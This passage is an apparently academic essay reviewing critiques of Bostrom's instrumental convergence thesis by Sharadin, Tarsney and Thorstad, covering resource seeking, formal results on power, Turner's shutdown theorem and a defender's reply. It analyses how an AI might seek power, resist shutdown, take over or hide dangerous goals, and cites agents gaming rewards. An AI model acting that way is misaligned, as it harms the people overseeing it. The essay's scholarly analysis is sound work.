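Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* concentrates on the pi agent. Sharadin quotes the whole passage about it from the end of Bostrom's 2012 paper and takes Bostrom to be arguing that a superintelligence has a reason to seek "extreme levels of physical resources" almost whatever its goals. An agent has such a reason if seeking the resources promotes one of its goals, so Sharadin asks what it takes for an act to promote a goal.

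Bostrom's phrase about increasing "the chances of the agent's goal being realized" suggests that an act promotes a goal by making success more probable. This leaves open what we should compare it with. One natural answer is the agent's chance of success just before it acts, but Sharadin shows that this goes wrong. Suppose an academic called Artie wants tenure:

| What Artie might do | Chance that he does it | Chance of tenure if he does |
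|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before he decides, his overall chance of tenure is about 91 percent. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 75 percent, so by this test publishing sporadically works against his goal. This result is absurd, because never publishing would leave him with almost no chance.

Sharadin solves the problem by comparing each act with an alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Claims about seeking extreme resources need a comparison too, and he argues that no comparison makes Bostrom's claim both true and frightening. Seeking extreme resources rather than none probably does promote almost any goal, but this matters only if an agent has to choose between everything and nothing. Sharadin gives the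 example of a man called Brett, who will do better at almost anything if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, which gives us little reason to avoid him.

He denies that seeking extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal, which would be more worrying if true. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with extreme wealth. Sharadin reaches a similar result with a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. An extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which the person has the gum.

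A goal like calculating pi has no natural stopping point, so these examples don't seem to cover it. Sharadin says Bostrom hasn't shown that most superintelligences would have open-ended goals. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He writes that he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail badly. An agent with an open-ended goal might do better to aim for a moderate amount of resources.

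This last point is probably his best, because it explains why the second half of the thesis doesn't follow from the first. It is much weaker for a singleton, which Bostrom argued could expand with few resources and no opposition. The gum example is also limited, because an agent that maximizes its chance of success might use spare resources to check that it really has the gum, as Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips does. Sharadin could answer that such a tiny gain is rarely worth the trouble, and for an agent with rivals he would usually be right.

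In the pi passage itself, Bostrom claims only that an agent with that kind of goal would have this reason "in many situations". Sharadin's "almost whatever" is closer to the claim about singletons in the same paper, without the condition that the agent has no rivals. In his final sentence he also quotes the line about the "default outcome" from the book, starting just after the word "plausible". (He gives the page as 140, evidently from an edition with different page numbers.)

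### What "by default" could mean for power

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks Bostrom and Omohundro had an important insight that nobody had yet stated precisely enough. He asks whether power is one of the goals the thesis covers.

On his account, agents have a default tendency to do something if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to do it. "Default" here refers to what we would expect an agent to do if we knew nothing about its final goals, whereas Bostrom uses the word for how building superintelligence is likely to turn out.

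Tarsney makes fewer assumptions than Gallow about what "random" means. He assumes that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't make a set of goals more or less likely, that no set of goals is impossible from the start, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

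He measures an agent's power by its *lotteries*, the different probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. An agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. He defines "larger" in four ways and proves a result for each:

| How position X gives more power than position Y | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery Y does, and others | More likely to choose X than Y |
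| X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every lottery Y does, and others, after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's set in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose X than Y |

Surviving usually gives an agent more power in the first two senses. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Tarsney thinks his results give some support to Bostrom's claims about survival and information, and more tentative support to the claim about resources.

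Tarsney's result and Gallow's finding of no general bias toward survival seem to conflict, but they can both be correct because they rest on different assumptions. Tarsney's argument treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes, which he says takes some idealizing. In Gallow's model they are different worlds, and Sia might strongly prefer either one. Which result is the better guide depends on whether real AI systems will care about such differences for their own sake, which an agent that wanted only digits of pi would not do.

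Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first option, which makes it certain to be satisfied, while the second gives it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which option gives an agent more of the power it would value unless we know what it wants.

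This uncertainty matters much less if an agent has a good chance at absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney says most such agents would be tempted by nearly absolute power unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it would require a very large sacrifice. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it usually carries great risks.

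A decisive strategic advantage is the sort of opportunity Tarsney has in mind. His result therefore supports the default-outcome argument at the step where it most needs support, from a mild interest in resources to an attempt to take over. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe. He also notes that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any topping the others suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

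### Three claims and a bank robbery

Thorstad, in his June 2026 paper, starts from the hedged 2012 wording, but his target is the argument that Carlsmith built from six premises. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal realization.** Several values would increase an agent's chances of success, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
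- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Carlsmith had suggested that people seem to want little power partly because power is hard to get, but Thorstad's imagined robbery would be easy and safe, so only his other values hold him back. He does pursue money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Robbing banks would go much further, and very few people would want to control all of humanity even if they could.

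Thorstad argues that goal pursuit leaves out how much power agents will seek, so it can't support a prediction of catastrophe. He then considers two ways to establish catastrophic goal pursuit.

The informal one, which he calls the argument from misalignment, is that people will soon deploy many AI systems with goals they didn't intend, and that such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He replies that a misaligned system can be harmless, such as a machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument requires machines that give little weight to not disempowering people, or that give much more weight to some goal that conflicts with it.

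Researchers have documented many smaller failures. One agent lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says that such examples often depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He also discusses Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

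That is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because the model was answering a hypothetical question and, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system with dangerous goals would have an incentive to hide them. But it does count against the idea that advanced machines must receive their goals as crude one-line instructions, as the pi agent does. Thorstad is also right that examples of small errors don't show that large ones are likely.

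### Sheep in Dreamland

The other way to establish catastrophic goal pursuit is the theorem of Turner and colleagues, to which Thorstad has three objections.

He calls one of them premise shifting. At most, the theorem suggests that agents will resist shutdown. This would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Power in the theorem also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek power in this sense too.

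He next objects that designers might easily remove the threat. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the two-room example, if Dreamland has 98 states, all worth different amounts, the best of the 100 final states is in Dreamland 98 times out of 100. Most goals now favor going there, by the theorem's way of counting. If that is a good prediction, designers have a simple way to make machines harmless. If the prediction fails because a clever agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

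The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most reshufflings would favor a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. To predict what machines will do, we would need to know how training gives them their goals, and the model leaves that out.

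The Dreamland case is the most damaging to the theorem as a forecast, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself. The theorem is about how many goals favor an action, and the case shows that this number can depend on how finely someone has divided up the states. Designers can change that division without changing anything the agent cares about.

### Which words the critics quote

| Author | What they quote from Bostrom | What they test or attack |
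|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The "broad spectrum" wording, which they cite to 2012 | Whether power is useful for most goals; they support a version of the thesis |
| Gallow | The thesis on page 109, the pi agent on page 116, and page 115 without "plausible" | The thesis, and the step from it to catastrophe |
| Sharadin | The 2012 passage on the pi agent, and page 115 from just after "plausible" | The claim that nearly any superintelligence has a reason to seek extreme resources |
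| Tarsney | The 2012 wording of the thesis | Whether power is a convergent goal; he partly defends the claim |
| Thorstad | The 2012 wording of the thesis | Catastrophic goal pursuit, which he thinks Carlsmith's argument needs |

Critics quote Bostrom's careful sentences as well as his most alarming one. Thorstad quotes a careful one to show how little it can support. Gallow and Sharadin leave out "plausible", but both also quote hedged passages at length, and Sharadin notes that Bostrom's claim doesn't cover every goal or every situation.

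### The best reply

A defender of Bostrom should probably concede that the thesis doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. The default-outcome argument doesn't need catastrophic goal pursuit to hold for a wide range of agents, because it concerns the first superintelligence. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, but on Bostrom's second premise the first superintelligence might have no comparable values. If such a machine had a decisive strategic advantage and maximized expected utility, Tarsney's result gives a reason to expect that it would have an incentive to take over.

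The conclusion also only needs to be plausible. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". A reader persuaded by Thorstad would lower the 0.7 for unlimited acquisition in the earlier numerical example, perhaps by a lot, but his objections give no reason to set it to zero.

Thorstad answers part of this by arguing that if language models learn a good deal about morality in ordinary training, decent values might not take a special effort, and Bostrom's second premise would be weaker than it looked in 2014. The defender can reply, as Bensinger did to Davis, that understanding values is different from sharing them. The dispute is then about what training produces, which neither the thesis nor the theorem can settle.

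The reply is less useful to Carlsmith. In his argument, AI systems must keep seeking power until nearly everyone has lost theirs, even though none of the systems may have much chance of winning outright. These conditions are closer to those in which Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little.
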